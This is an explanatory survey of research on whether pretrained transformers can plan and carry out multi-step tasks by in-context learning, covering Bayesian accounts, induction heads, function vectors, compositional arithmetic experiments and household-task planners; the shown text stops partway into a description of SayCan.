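# Planning and multi-step tasks by in-context learning in pretrained transformers

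## Background: pretrained models, prompts and what counts as planning

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text. Nearly all large ones are transformers, an architecture that dates from 2017, and they start with pretraining, a long stage of training on an enormous body of text. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) reported that a pretrained model could perform a wide range of tasks from a few lines of prompt, with no further training. Most of those tasks were short, such as translating a sentence, adding two numbers or answering a question. Planning is harder because the steps have to work together, and a step that looks sensible by itself can ruin a later one. Researchers disagree over whether a prompt can get a pretrained model to plan, partly because they use "planning" and "without fine-tuning"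 to mean several different things.

### From context to next token

A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Its context is the whole run of tokens available when it makes a prediction: the prompt, plus anything the model has written so far. The standard account, which van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, give in textbook form, goes roughly like this:

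1. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and adds information about the token's position.
2. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, 96 of them in GPT-3, the largest model in the 2020 experiments. In each layer an attention step passes information between tokens, and a small feed-forward network then reworks each vector separately.
3. From the vector at the last position, a final step computes one score $z_w$ for every token $w$ in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities.

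The attention step is

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The model computes a query, a key and a value from each token's vector and collects them in the matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key measures how much the second token matters to the first. Dividing these scores by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in each key, keeps them from growing too large, and the softmax function turns them into weights that sum to 1. The token then receives the weighted sum of the values. A mask blocks later tokens, so each token can use information only from itself and earlier tokens.

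Softmax appears again in the last step, where it gives the probability of each candidate for the next token:

$$P(x_{t+1}=w\mid x_1,\dots,x_t)=\frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}$$

The program that runs the model picks a token, either the most probable one or a random draw from the distribution, and appends it to the context. The model then runs again on the longer context, so a 200-token answer takes 200 predictions. The model processes the tokens it has already generated in the same way as the prompt. Later predictions can therefore use earlier intermediate results, but a wrong step also remains in the context and can cause errors in everything after it.

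This loop has no planning stage. If a transformer looks ahead, it does so in the text it writes or in its activations, the intermediate vectors that its layers compute. The layers compute different activations for each context, using weights (or parameters) that change only in training.

Pretraining adjusts the parameters $\Theta$ so as to raise the probability of real text, token by token. For a text $u_0,\dots,u_n$ and a window of $k$ earlier tokens it maximises

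$$\sum_i \log P(u_i\mid u_{i-k},\dots,u_{i-1};\Theta)$$

During pretraining, the model always receives the correct earlier tokens, even when it would have predicted different ones. This is called teacher forcing. When the model generates text, it has to continue from its own output. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model.

### In-context learning

GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion parameters, is the historical starting point for learning from the prompt. Brown and colleagues gave it tasks in three ways. A zero-shot prompt held only an instruction, a one-shot prompt added one solved example (a demonstration, or shot), and a few-shot prompt held as many as would fit, typically 10 to 100, in a context of 2,048 tokens. One of their tests put a random punctuation mark or space between the letters of a word and asked for the word back. A short few-shot prompt in that style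 could look like this:

```
k.i!t/c h.e!n = kitchen
t!e/a p.o/t = teapot
c/u.p!b o/a.r!d =
```

For a model that has picked up the pattern, the most likely continuation is "cupboard", even though no line of the prompt states the rule. GPT-3 solved about 8% of such items with an instruction alone, 45% with one demonstration, and 67% with 100 demonstrations. The weights did not change, so the whole gain came from the prompt.

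Brown and colleagues acknowledged that it was unclear why demonstrations help. A model may learn a new task from them, or they may only help it recognise a task it met in pretraining. They placed tasks on a spectrum between the two. The ability to translate must come from pretraining, since a handful of sentence pairs cannot teach a language. Unscrambling artificial letter strings looked more like learning on the spot, although similar strings may have appeared in the training text. The same ambiguity applies to planning, where a demonstration may teach a model how to solve a problem or only select a skill it already has.

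In-context learning, then, is a change in what a model does that comes from its prompt alone, with frozen weights. For demonstrations $(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_K,y_K)$ and a new input $x_{test}$, *Reason Analogically via Cross-domain Prior Knowledge* (2026) puts it as

$$y_{test}\sim P_{LM}(y_{test}\mid x_1,y_1,\dots,x_K,y_K,x_{test})$$

The demonstrations are conditions, written to the right of the bar, and $P_{LM}$ itself does not change. Plain instructions can also be conditions, and *From Weights to Activations* (2026) counts them as in-context learning, along with prompts that elicit a chain of thought, meaning intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, van Duijn and colleagues report that scores rose from 16% to 47% when the demonstrations included worked steps. A prompt can also contain a record of actions and the feedback on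 them, which *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) also treats as adaptation through context.

A model loses what it learned from a text once that text leaves the context, unless someone puts it into the next prompt. Some researchers try to avoid this by updating the model's weights while it works. *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026) reports that such updates cut the prediction loss of models with standard attention by 5 to 20% over a document. This method may be useful, but it is not in-context learning in the sense above, because the weights change during the task.

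### Two senses of "without fine-tuning"

Fine-tuning means further training on data for a particular purpose, and in 2020 it usually meant training on thousands of labelled examples of a single task. GPT-3 was used without fine-tuning. Its weights stayed frozen while it did a task, and it had received no training of any kind after pretraining.

Nearly all models in use in 2026 are "without fine-tuning" only in the first of these two senses. Their weights are frozen when somebody prompts them, as GPT-3's were, but developers have already put them through post-training, which covers all training after pretraining. Van Duijn and colleagues describe the usual stages: fine-tuning on instructions and worked chains of reasoning, tuning towards answers that people prefer, and, for subjects such as mathematics and code, reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can check. A reasoning model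 is one whose post-training, usually by reinforcement learning, has trained it to write long chains of thought.

Base models have become a somewhat specialist product. OpenAI's *davinci-002* page describes this successor to the GPT-3 base model as "not trained with instruction following" and directs most customers to other models. In its *GPT-4 API general availability* announcement, OpenAI labelled the interface for such models "legacy" and said it had no plans to release new public models on it. Researchers who want to know exactly how a model was trained can use open projects such as Pythia and OLMo, which publish their whole training pipelines.

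Whether a model has been post-trained affects what an experiment can show. If a reasoning model solves a puzzle given in its prompt, that is evidence that frozen weights plus a prompt are enough for this puzzle, but not that next-token pretraining was enough, because the skill may come from post-training, possibly on puzzles of the same kind. Only a base model can support the stronger claim, and even then the result needs careful interpretation. Pretraining data now often shifts towards mathematics and code in the later stages, so a recent base model may have been trained on far more worked solutions than GPT-3 was.

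### Planning, recall and execution

Planning is choosing actions and their order based on what they lead to. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Automated Planning* (2025) defines a planning problem as $P=(S,A,T,s_{init},G)$, where $S$ is the set of possible states, $A$ is the set of actions, $T$ is a transition function that gives the state each action leads to, $s_{init}$ is the starting state and $G$ is the goal. A plan is a sequence of actions that gets from $s_{init}$ to $G$.

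Suppose a visitor is making tea in a kitchen where the kettle doesn't fit under the tap, so she has to carry water to it in the only mug. She takes each of five actions once: fill the mug at the tap, empty it into the kettle, boil the kettle, pour the boiled water back into the mug, and add a teabag to the mug. Adding the teabag first, as many people do, would spoil the tea because the mug could no longer carry clean water to the kettle. Only three of the 120 possible orders work, because the four water steps must happen in the order listed and the teabag can go in only after the mug has been emptied into the kettle.

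Planning how to make tea means working out the steps from the kettle, the tap and the mug rather than reciting a remembered plan, though an observer usually couldn't tell which had happened. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) argues that language models look like planners because they perform "universal approximate retrieval" and readers mistake general knowledge about plans for plans that somebody could execute. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) locates the gap in the interactions between steps. Proposing plausible steps is a separate task from making sure that they don't interfere with each other, and a wedding plan or a recipe rarely tests the second task, because the judge is forgiving or the steps hardly interact. Both papers also warn that a person who keeps correcting a model's plan until it works has done the planning.

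Both papers predate reasoning models, so their negative conclusions about what models can do need fresh evidence. The distinction between recalling a plan and making one holds up better, though some cases are borderline. A visitor who recalls the usual recipe but moves one step is partly recalling and partly planning. It seems best to treat planning as a matter of degree, based on how much of the order the visitor had to work out for this particular kitchen.

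Execution is different again. If the host has left a note listing the five steps in an order that works, the visitor only has to carry them out. She could still fail by losing her place or spilling the water, but we couldn't tell from that whether she could have written the note.

Behaviour can be predictable without being planned. If someone fills a kettle, we can predict that she will switch it on, even if she decides each step only when she gets to it. Similarly, a text about making tea is likely to include the word "pour". If an observer can predict from a model's activations that "pour" will appear, the activations may contain a plan to use the word, or they may only show that the text is about tea.

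### Where a plan can be

The prompt can contain the plan that a model follows. A model that does well with such a prompt has shown that it can carry out a plan. To show that it can also plan, an experimenter has to establish that the prompt did not already give away the steps and their order. This is harder to establish when the prompt includes demonstrations, because a solved example of a different problem supplies part of the answer, and how much it supplies depends on how similar the two problems are.

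The model can also write out a plan before acting, as the visitor might write a list before making the tea. People can read the plan, and a program called a verifier can check whether each step obeys the rules and whether the last step reaches the goal. For the tea, it would accept any of the three working orders and reject the other 117. Passing is good evidence of planning only if the problem is unfamiliar enough that the model couldn't solve it by recall. A plan that passes may still not guide what the model does. An experimenter can test this by changing a step in the plan and watching whether the model's later actions change with it.

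A model has a latent plan if its activations hold a plan before any of it appears in the text. The same output could be produced with or without such a plan, so the evidence for one has to be causal. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) counts a model as planning only if an internal representation of a later word or concept causes the model to produce it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes information that a researcher can read out of the activations from information that the model has been shown to use.

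When a transformer with frozen weights completes a multi-step task, it may have followed steps given in the prompt, recalled a memorized procedure that happened to fit, or worked out the order itself, either in its written output or in its internal computation. Its weights didn't change during the task, but like nearly every model now in use, it may have been trained on similar tasks after pretraining. Success alone therefore doesn't show whether the model chose the steps by what they lead to, or whether pretraining was enough to make it able to.

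## Seven-digit addition: how a prompt selects known skills and chains them

A frozen model could complete a multi-step task without learning anything new if it already has the skill for each step and the prompt triggers those skills in the right order. Long addition is a convenient test. A model that can add six-digit numbers but not seven-digit ones could split off the last digits, add the two parts separately and combine the results. This section first covers how a few demonstrations change a model's behavior on a single step, then whether a prompt can get it to carry out the whole procedure.

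### Selecting one known task

One influential account treats the prompt as evidence about which task is going on. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, start from the fact that documents hang together. A short biography tends to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation, and a model that predicts such a page well has to infer early on what kind of page it is. They call this hidden theme a concept. The model's prediction is then an average over all concepts, each weighted by how probable it is given the prompt:

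$$p(\text{output}\mid\text{prompt})=\int p(\text{output}\mid\text{concept},\text{prompt})\;p(\text{concept}\mid\text{prompt})\;d(\text{concept})$$

Their example is a prompt that gives Albert Einstein as German and Mahatma Gandhi as Indian and then breaks off after "Marie Curie was". GPT-3's most probable continuation is "Polish". Ordinary pages don't jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", so the prompt as a whole is very unlikely text. It is still far more likely under the biography concept than under most others, and that is enough. If $\theta^*$ is the right concept, Bayes' rule multiplies the weight of a rival $\theta$, relative to $\theta^*$, by $e^{n\,r_n(\theta)}$ after $n$ demonstrations, where

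$$r_n(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\log\frac{p(\text{prompt}\mid\theta)}{p(\text{prompt}\mid\theta^*)}$$

When this average settles at a negative number, the rival's weight shrinks exponentially. Xie and colleagues proved that the prediction then becomes the best possible, under some technical assumptions, if two conditions hold. Pretraining must have included the right concept, and each demonstration must provide more evidence to distinguish that concept from its rivals than the unnatural joins between demonstrations obscure. In a small artificial language built to match the theory, accuracy rose with more demonstrations and with longer ones. This held for both transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of network, so the account isn't tied to one architecture.

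Some demonstrations are much better evidence of the intended task than others. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a prompt that pairs Japan with Tokyo and France with Paris, then asks about the USA. Tokyo and Paris are both the capitals and the largest cities of their countries, so the answer could be Washington or New York. If the pairs are Australia with Sydney and Turkey with Istanbul, New York is the clear answer, because neither city is a capital.

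Suppose, for illustration, that the model starts with odds of nine to one in favour of "capital" over "largest city", and that each rule gives 98% probability to its own answer and 1% to the other rule's city. Tokyo and Paris each multiply the odds by 0.98/0.98, which leaves them at nine to one, and a hundred more pairs like these wouldn't change them. Sydney and Istanbul each multiply the odds by 0.01/0.98, which raises the probability of "largest city" to more than 99.9%.

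Tong and colleagues found a similar gap in real models, on a task that matches countries with sports. Qwen3-235B-A22B, a large open model from Alibaba, got 60% right when eight demonstrations used distinctive national sports, but only 20% when several rules could explain the demonstrations. They also gave the model three-digit sums with a multiplication sign in place of the plus. The probabilities of the correct digits were unstable at first but settled as the number of demonstrations increased, up to 50. When each demonstration used a randomly chosen wrong sign, the probabilities stayed erratic. A misleading label seems to do limited harm if it misleads in the same way every time.

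Real models probably aren't exact Bayesian learners. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that language models violate the martingale property, which a Bayesian learner must satisfy when the order of the examples carries no information. Roughly, the property requires the learner's current forecast to equal the average of the forecasts it would make after one more example drawn from its own predictions. Tong and colleagues use the Bayesian predictor as a reference and add a separate error term for the actual model's distance from it, which seems the right way to read the theory.

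### Induction heads and function vectors

Bayes' rule describes which task the model should select, but a transformer has to compute that selection with its layers. Each layer runs several attention steps, called heads, in parallel, and researchers have looked for heads that select the task.

The best-known candidate is the induction head. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines it as an attention head that makes $[B]$ more probable after the sequence $[A][B]\dots[A]$. For example, if each name is one token and a story mentions Zorvan Pell, then later repeats "Zorvan", the head makes "Pell" more probable as the next token.

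1. In an earlier layer, a head copies information from each token into the vector of the token after it. The vector for "Pell" now records that "Zorvan" came just before.
2. At the second "Zorvan", the induction head's query matches the keys of tokens that followed "Zorvan" earlier, so most of its attention goes to "Pell".
3. The head copies "Pell" into the current vector in a form that raises that token's score, and "Pell" becomes a more probable next token.

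This works for names that never occurred in pretraining, because the rule doesn't depend on what $A$ and $B$ are. Olsson and colleagues proposed that heads of this type, matching similar tokens as well as identical ones, account for most in-context learning. Across 34 transformers, they found that induction heads form early in training, just as the models suddenly get better at using context. They described their evidence as causal for small models and mainly correlational for large ones.

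Repeating an earlier token won't produce New York, however, since New York isn't in the prompt. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found something that could. They ran a model on many prompts that demonstrated one task, such as giving antonyms, and averaged each head's output at the last token. Then they shuffled the answers in the demonstrations so that the prompt no longer showed the task, restored one head at a time to its average from the intact prompts, and measured how far the correct answer's probability recovered. The function vector for task $t$ is the sum of the averaged outputs $\bar{a}^t$ over the set $\mathcal{A}$ of heads with the largest effects:

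$$v_t=\sum_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\bar{a}^{\,t}$$

In GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, $\mathcal{A}$ has just ten heads. When Todd and colleagues added $v_t$ to a middle layer while the model processed a prompt with no demonstrations, average accuracy on six tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5%. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, it rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. These averages include only queries the model could already answer with ten demonstrations. Todd and colleagues conclude that the vector triggers a procedure the model already has, rather than carrying out the task itself. This fits the Bayesian picture well, with the vector as a sort of label for the selected task.

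Whether function-vector heads or induction heads matter more depends on the measure. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, disabled heads in 12 models with up to seven billion parameters. Few-shot accuracy fell sharply without the function-vector heads. Disabling induction heads while sparing the function-vector heads lowered accuracy about as little as disabling random heads, at least in models above a billion parameters. Induction heads mattered more in all but the smallest models on a measure used earlier by Olsson and colleagues, which is how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Some tasks also clearly require induction heads. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that without them, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance on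 artificial token sequences, though a three-billion-parameter model stayed somewhat above it.

Neither mechanism explains how a model would carry out a series of steps, let alone choose one. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (Ye, Jia and Ren, 2025) comes closest to connecting them to multi-step tasks. Ye and colleagues gave models sums whose answers were all one too high, such as 1+1=3 and 2+2=5, followed by 3+3. The intended answer, 7, requires ordinary addition and then an extra +1 that only the demonstrations reveal. All six models tested, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, improved as the number of demonstrations grew, and two of the newer ones were nearly perfect with eight. Copying can't explain these results, because the researchers left out items whose answer already appeared in the prompt.

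Ye and colleagues traced the extra step in Google's Gemma-2 9B to a circuit resembling an induction head. At each demonstrated answer, some heads register the difference from the ordinary sum. Later heads carry that difference to the final equals sign, where it shifts the answer by one. When the researchers replaced the outputs of six of these later heads with outputs from a prompt of ordinary sums, accuracy on the altered task dropped from 86% to zero, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. So a prompt can add an unexpected second step to a familiar skill within a single prediction, though the chain is short and every demonstration shows the result of the whole chain.

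### Chaining tasks when the whole is unknown

The Bayesian account has trouble with new tasks, because a task that had no weight in pretraining still has none after the demonstrations, however many the prompt contains. This is because a task's weight after the demonstrations is proportional to its prior weight times the probability of the demonstrations under that task. If seven-digit addition is such a task, a thousand solved sums can only shift weight among the tasks the model already knows.

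Off-by-one addition is uncommon on the web, but a defender of the theory can reply that pretraining covered something broader, like "a familiar operation with a small change", so it isn't a clear counterexample. We have no list of a real model's latent tasks to check, and Tong and colleagues concede that they can't show that a task has zero probability for Qwen. The zero prior is best treated as an assumption about an idealised predictor.

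Their way around it is to avoid selecting the whole task. Suppose the target function is a chain of $K$ known ones, $f_{t^\dagger}=f_{t_{K-1}}\circ\cdots\circ f_{t_0}$, and each of $N$ demonstrations shows all the intermediate results. Every step then has $N$ solved examples of its own. At step $k$ the model receives the instruction for that step, those $N$ examples and the current state, and it only has to recognise one known task. The final answer can be wrong only if at least one step goes wrong, and the probability of that is at most the sum of the probabilities for the separate steps. For large enough $N$ this gives

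$$\left|M(y\mid z_N)-p(y\mid x,t^\dagger)\right|\le\sum_{k}\beta_k e^{-\alpha_k N}+\sum_{k}\varepsilon_k$$

The left side is the gap between the probability that the actual model $M$ gives to answer $y$ when prompted with $z_N$ and the probability of $y$ for input $x$ under the target task. On the right, $\alpha_k$ measures how quickly the demonstrations separate step $k$ from rival tasks, and $\beta_k$ covers difficulties that don't depend on $N$, such as a low prior. Both sums run over the $K$ steps, and $\varepsilon_k$ is the model's departure from the Bayesian reference at step $k$.

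As an example with invented values, suppose a task has 20 steps, each with $\beta_k=2$, $\alpha_k=0.5$ and a model error of 0.01. With four demonstrations, the exponential part is 5.4, which is useless because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. It falls to about 0.73 with eight demonstrations and to 0.013 with sixteen. The model error adds 0.2 in this example, however many demonstrations there are. If one step is ambiguous, with its $\alpha_k$ lowered to 0.1, that step alone contributes 0.40 with sixteen demonstrations, nearly twice as much as everything else together.

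This sum is only an upper limit, so measured errors need not grow as fast over long runs. It also assumes that each step is a fresh call to the model, with only that step's prompt in the context. If the model writes all its steps into one context, the limit needs further error terms.

Tong and colleagues tested the argument in a small artificial setting, where they could keep the whole task out of the training data. All the arithmetic was modulo 17, meaning that only the remainder after division by 17 counts. They trained five transformers on three tasks, $x+1$, $2x$ and $x-3$, but never on $2x-1$, which the three produce in sequence. Starting from 10, the chain gives 11, then 5 (22 minus 17), then 2, which is also the remainder of $2\times10-1$. A control plan of the same length, $x+2$, $2x-2$ and $x-3$, reaches the same answer, but the models had been trained only on its last step. The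 table gives the probability of a wrong answer.

| Demonstrations | Answering directly | Plan of practised steps | Plan with two unpractised steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.964 | 0.456 | 0.877 |
| 4 | 0.974 | 0.072 | 0.877 |
| 16 | 0.963 | 0.016 | 0.904 |
| 64 | 0.965 | 0.008 | 0.898 |

A random guess among 17 numbers is wrong 94% of the time, so the direct answers were no better than guessing, even with 64 demonstrations. The control plan shows that writing out intermediate results does not explain the improvement. The bound was also tight here. With four demonstrations, the errors of the three practised steps summed to 0.0736, and the whole chain had an error of 0.0725.

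### Two plans for a long sum

The experiment with seven-digit numbers used Llama 3.2, a Meta model with three billion parameters that could already add numbers of up to five digits. Tong and colleagues first fine-tuned it on 20,000 six-digit additions. They used LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights alone. They then gave it 10,000 training examples for each operation in one of two plans. Both plans are correct, as their example of 1,234,561 + 1,323,212 shows:

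- The last-digit plan sets aside the final 1 and 2, adds 123,456 and 132,321 to get 255,777, multiplies by 10, adds 1 and 2 separately, and combines 2,557,770 with 3.
- The millions plan splits each number into 1,000,000 and a remainder, adds the millions and the remainders separately, and combines 2,000,000 with 557,773.

The fine-tuning covered only the operations in the last-digit plan. With that plan, the model did substantially better than when it answered directly. It carried out the early steps almost perfectly and made most of its mistakes in the final combining step. With the millions plan, its accuracy dropped from step to step, and the result was often worse than with no plan. People would probably find the millions plan at least as easy, and its example even contains a six-digit addition of the kind the model had practised. Whether a plan helps seems to depend on what this model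 can do reliably, which isn't obvious from reading the plan.

This result is easy to overinterpret because fine-tuning had already put the component skills into the weights, which were frozen only during the test. Much of the gap between the two plans may come from the 10,000 training examples per operation. The comparison with direct answers is more informative because both conditions use the same weights, although even there, fine-tuning had covered the step that combines the parts.

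The other limit, which matters more for planning, is that the experimenters supplied the plan. Tong and colleagues state that they study how the model executes a given decomposition, not how it discovers one. The model didn't have to do the planning, which here means noticing that a seven-digit sum reduces to a six-digit sum and a one-digit sum. In the tea example, the host left a note on the counter and had also drilled the visitor in every step.

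### Composing skills from demonstrations

A harder test is to show the skills in the prompt and leave the model to infer how to combine them. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses nine such tasks, each combining two simple operations. In one, an asterisk before two words means "replace each with its opposite" and a hash sign after them means "swap them". The prompt mixes examples of each operation alone with a few examples of both together, and the query "\* Rich Humble #" should give "Proud Poor". The models can already produce opposites, but they have to learn what the symbols mean from the prompt.

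More examples of the combined task improved accuracy, but more examples of the simple operations reduced it. Llama-13B lost 7.5% in average accuracy when the number of examples for each operation went from 2 to 30, and most of the 12 models showed the same trend. Often a model matched the query to one simple operation and carried out only that, and this happened more often when the prompt contained more examples of the operation. The Bayesian account helps explain this, since thirty examples of finding opposites are strong evidence that the task is finding opposites.

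Showing intermediate results didn't reliably help. With 30 examples of each operation and two of the combined task, worked steps lowered the average score for five of the 12 models. In one case, the model correctly turned "Grow Respect" into "Shrink Disrespect" and only had to swap the words, but it took the opposites again as well and answered "Respect Grow". Liu and colleagues got better results by labelling the steps. They rewrote each simple example as a fragment of the full task, with question marks for the missing parts. An example of finding opposites, for instance, filled in steps 1 and 2 but not step 3. Llama-65B scored 63.4% with ordinary examples, 64.0% with worked steps and 75.7% with labelled ones. Eleven of the 12 models did better with labels than with ordinary examples. Newer models may need the labels less, since Llama 3.3 70B got almost all of its improvement from worked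 steps alone, which raised its score from 77.2% to 92.2%. Liu and colleagues tested no frontier systems, and the models they used are now well behind the best.

Their theory suggests why the labels matter. In a hypothetical 20-step task, each step uses one of 100 possible skills, and any two skills give different outputs on more than 10% of inputs. If the learner treats the task as one block, their bound requires about 950 examples to get the error under 10% with 95% confidence. If the examples show every intermediate result and the learner knows which step each result belongs to, about 106 examples are enough to identify all 20 skills. Tong and colleagues' bound also relies on this information, since it assumes separate examples for each step. In both cases, the prompt's writer has already divided the task into steps and put them in order.

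Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, looked for a purer case, in which composing and copying lead to different answers. Their prompts define endings for made-up words. A shortened prompt in this style could be:

```
small dob = dob-il
big tem = tem-or
one fip = fip-um
many gan = gan-ek
small one lud = lud-il-um
small many rop = rop-il-ek
big one vin = vin-or-um
big many zat =
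```

Combining the definitions of "big" and "many" gives the correct form, "zat-or-ek", while copying the ending of the closest example, "big one", gives "zat-or-um". Yang and colleagues compared the probabilities of the two forms in 17 models. Six gave at least 70% of the combined probability to the copied form, eight gave that much to the correct one, and three fell in between. Qwen3-8B ranked the correct form first among four candidates on every prompt, and wrote it on 93% of prompts when it wasn't shown candidates. Pythia-12B, a larger model, ranked it first on 7% of prompts and wrote it on 3%.

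They also blocked attention from the answer position to chosen words. Blocking the closest example's ending made the smaller Pythia-2.8B switch to favouring the correct form. Blocking the word for the requested value ("many", in the prompt above) made Qwen3-8B favour the copy. Both models could use the prompt, but different parts of it controlled their answers.

The most useful evidence on whether pretraining is enough is their timeline of OLMo-2-7B, whose developers released checkpoints from throughout pretraining. By about 340 billion tokens, the model could apply each ending separately. At some point between 336 and 630 billion, the requested value replaced the closest example as the main influence on the answer. The model's accuracy at picking the correct form out of four rose above chance only at around 1.5 trillion tokens, and the model wrote that form on 15% of prompts only by about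 3.6 trillion. These checkpoints precede any post-training, so next-token pretraining can evidently produce some ability to compose, on a two-part task whose order the demonstrations show. The token counts shouldn't be taken as general. When arbitrary codes replaced the word endings, the same model passed chance at roughly 143 billion tokens. Of 16 other series of checkpoints, 11 never met the accuracy criterion.

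Targeted training closes the gap quickly. Yang and colleagues continued the pretraining of SmolLM2-1.7B, a small open model, with 3% of the text replaced by artificial documents that define endings and then use them. After 50 million tokens, the model almost never preferred the copied form, and it wrote the correct form on 56% of prompts. In a smaller model, they tried suppressing the heads that favoured copying, but the model still never wrote the correct form. When they trained five larger models on similar documents, all five came close to a perfect score on the made-up words. But by the standard they had set in advance, none improved on other tests of composition, and two got worse on one of them.

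## Household tasks: plans the model writes into its own context

In the arithmetic experiments, people had worked out the steps before the model saw the problem. When asked to put a clean plate on the dining table, the model has to work out the steps itself, and the simplest way is to have it write them down. In 2022 several research groups tried this with frozen models, in simulated homes and on real robots. Critics soon questioned whether the written plans contributed to the results.

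### Why writing a step down can help

A model that has written "find a mug, rinse it, then fill it" into its context can still attend to "rinse it" twenty actions later, so it doesn't have to work out the order again. However, nothing forces its later predictions to use the written subgoal.

Writing also gives the model more computation. In a single prediction, information passes through the layers once, so the number of layers limits how many operations the model can do in sequence, each using the result of the one before. For example, a model might have to track the order of five jars, labelled A to E, as someone rearranges them. If it writes the new order after every move, as in BACDE and then BADCE, each prediction needs only the latest order and one more move. To give the final order at once, it would have to process all the moves in one pass through the layers, however many there are.

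Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, made this idea precise. They considered transformers with a fixed number of layers that round every number to a fixed number of bits. For inputs of $n$ tokens and any polynomial $T$, they proved that

$$\mathsf{SIZE}[T(n)]\subseteq\mathsf{CoT}[T(n),\log n,1]$$

The left side is the set of problems that a logic circuit with roughly $T(n)$ gates can solve. The right side is the set that such a transformer can solve if it first writes roughly $T(n)$ intermediate tokens, using vectors whose length grows with $\log n$. (The 1 stands for fixed precision.) The proof constructs a transformer that writes out the circuit gate by gate:

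1. The vector for the current position records the type of the next gate, such as AND or NOT, and which earlier values the gate needs.
2. Attention fetches those values from the input or from tokens the model has already written.
3. A feed-forward network computes the gate's output, and the model writes it as the next token.

Once a gate's output is written as a token, the transformer can compute the next gate starting from its first layer, so the circuit can be much deeper than the transformer. Without written steps, transformers of this kind can't tell whether a long string has an odd or even number of ones. Li and colleagues show that the same limit holds if the number of steps grows only logarithmically with the input length. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) also finds that a logarithmic number of steps adds little power, while a number proportional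 to the input length adds more on sequential problems.

The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, possibly different ones for each input length, but not that pretraining would find them or that a model would write useful steps. The claim that a problem can't be solved without written steps sometimes depends on unproved conjectures. For the five jars, the proof needs no conjecture if precision is fixed, but if precision can grow with $\log n$, it assumes that the circuit classes $\mathsf{TC}^0$ and $\mathsf{NC}^1$ are different.

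Li and colleagues also trained small transformers from scratch to combine rearrangements of five objects. Without written steps, accuracy mostly stayed around 20%, the rate expected from guessing among five options. In one control, they trained models to predict the intermediate results without ever placing those results in the input, and these models failed too. The benefit therefore came from having the results in the context, not from the extra training data. Household tasks seldom need long calculations like this, so the shopping-list benefit probably matters more for them.

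### Sensible plans that a simulator rejects

In *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022) tested whether pretrained models can plan household tasks without further training. Their prompt gave the steps for one example task, then the name of a new task, such as "Get glass of milk". The model wrote the whole plan without any information about the room. The researchers tested 88 tasks in VirtualHome, a household simulator with 42 basic actions, and measured whether the plans were executable and correct. A plan is executable if the simulator can parse every step and no step breaks its rules, for example by taking milk from a closed fridge. A plan is correct if human raters agree that the steps would complete the task.

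| Who wrote the plan | Executable | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B, in its own words | 7.8% | 77.9% |
| GPT-3 175B, with translated steps | 73.1% | 66.1% |
| Codex 12B, in its own words | 18.1% | 64.9% |
| Codex 12B, with translated steps | 78.6% | 54.9% |
| People | 100% | 70.1% |

GPT-3's lead over people in the last column is uncertain, because the standard errors are five to six points and people had to write their plans in a restricted interface. The gap between the two columns is much clearer. GPT-3 usually wrote a plan that readers found sensible but the simulator couldn't run. For example, "microwave the chocolate milk" doesn't match any action in VirtualHome.

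Huang and colleagues' remedy was to translate each step as the model wrote it. They first chose the demonstration whose task was most similar to the new one. At each step the planner proposed several phrases $\hat{a}$, and a second frozen model helped to pick one of the simulator's 47,522 allowed steps $a_e$:

$$\underset{a_e}{\operatorname{argmax}}\left[\max_{\hat{a}}\;C\big(f(\hat{a}),f(a_e)\big)+\beta\,P_\theta(\hat{a})\right]$$

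Here $f$ turns a phrase into a vector, $C$ measures how similar two vectors are, $P_\theta(\hat{a})$ is the average log probability that the planner gives to the phrase, and $\beta$ is the weight on that log probability. The program then added the chosen step to the prompt in the simulator's vocabulary, and the planner continued from there.

When the researchers translated the steps only after the planner had finished, the executable share fell from 73% to 40% for GPT-3 and from 79% to 55% for Codex. Replacing earlier text evidently changed what the models wrote next. But the plans' overlap with human-written programs hardly changed, so the corrections probably made steps easier to run without improving the plan itself.

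The GPT-3 models here were base models, while Codex had been trained further on program code, so next-token pretraining was enough to produce plausible household plans from one demonstration. These plans are weaker evidence of planning in the stricter sense, because many web pages describe how to get a glass of milk, and a model that never sees the room can't adapt its plan to it. The correctness rating can also require very little. GPT-2, one of the smallest models, expanded "Go to sleep" into the single step "Go to bed", and raters sometimes accepted answers like this. Adding people's own how-to descriptions to the prompt raised Codex's overlap with human programs from 25% to 33%, so part of its difficulty was guessing which of several reasonable plans the annotators had in mind.

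*Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (2022) dealt with the missing room in a different way. Its method, SayCan, gives a robot a fixed set of trained skills and scores each skill $a$ with two factors:

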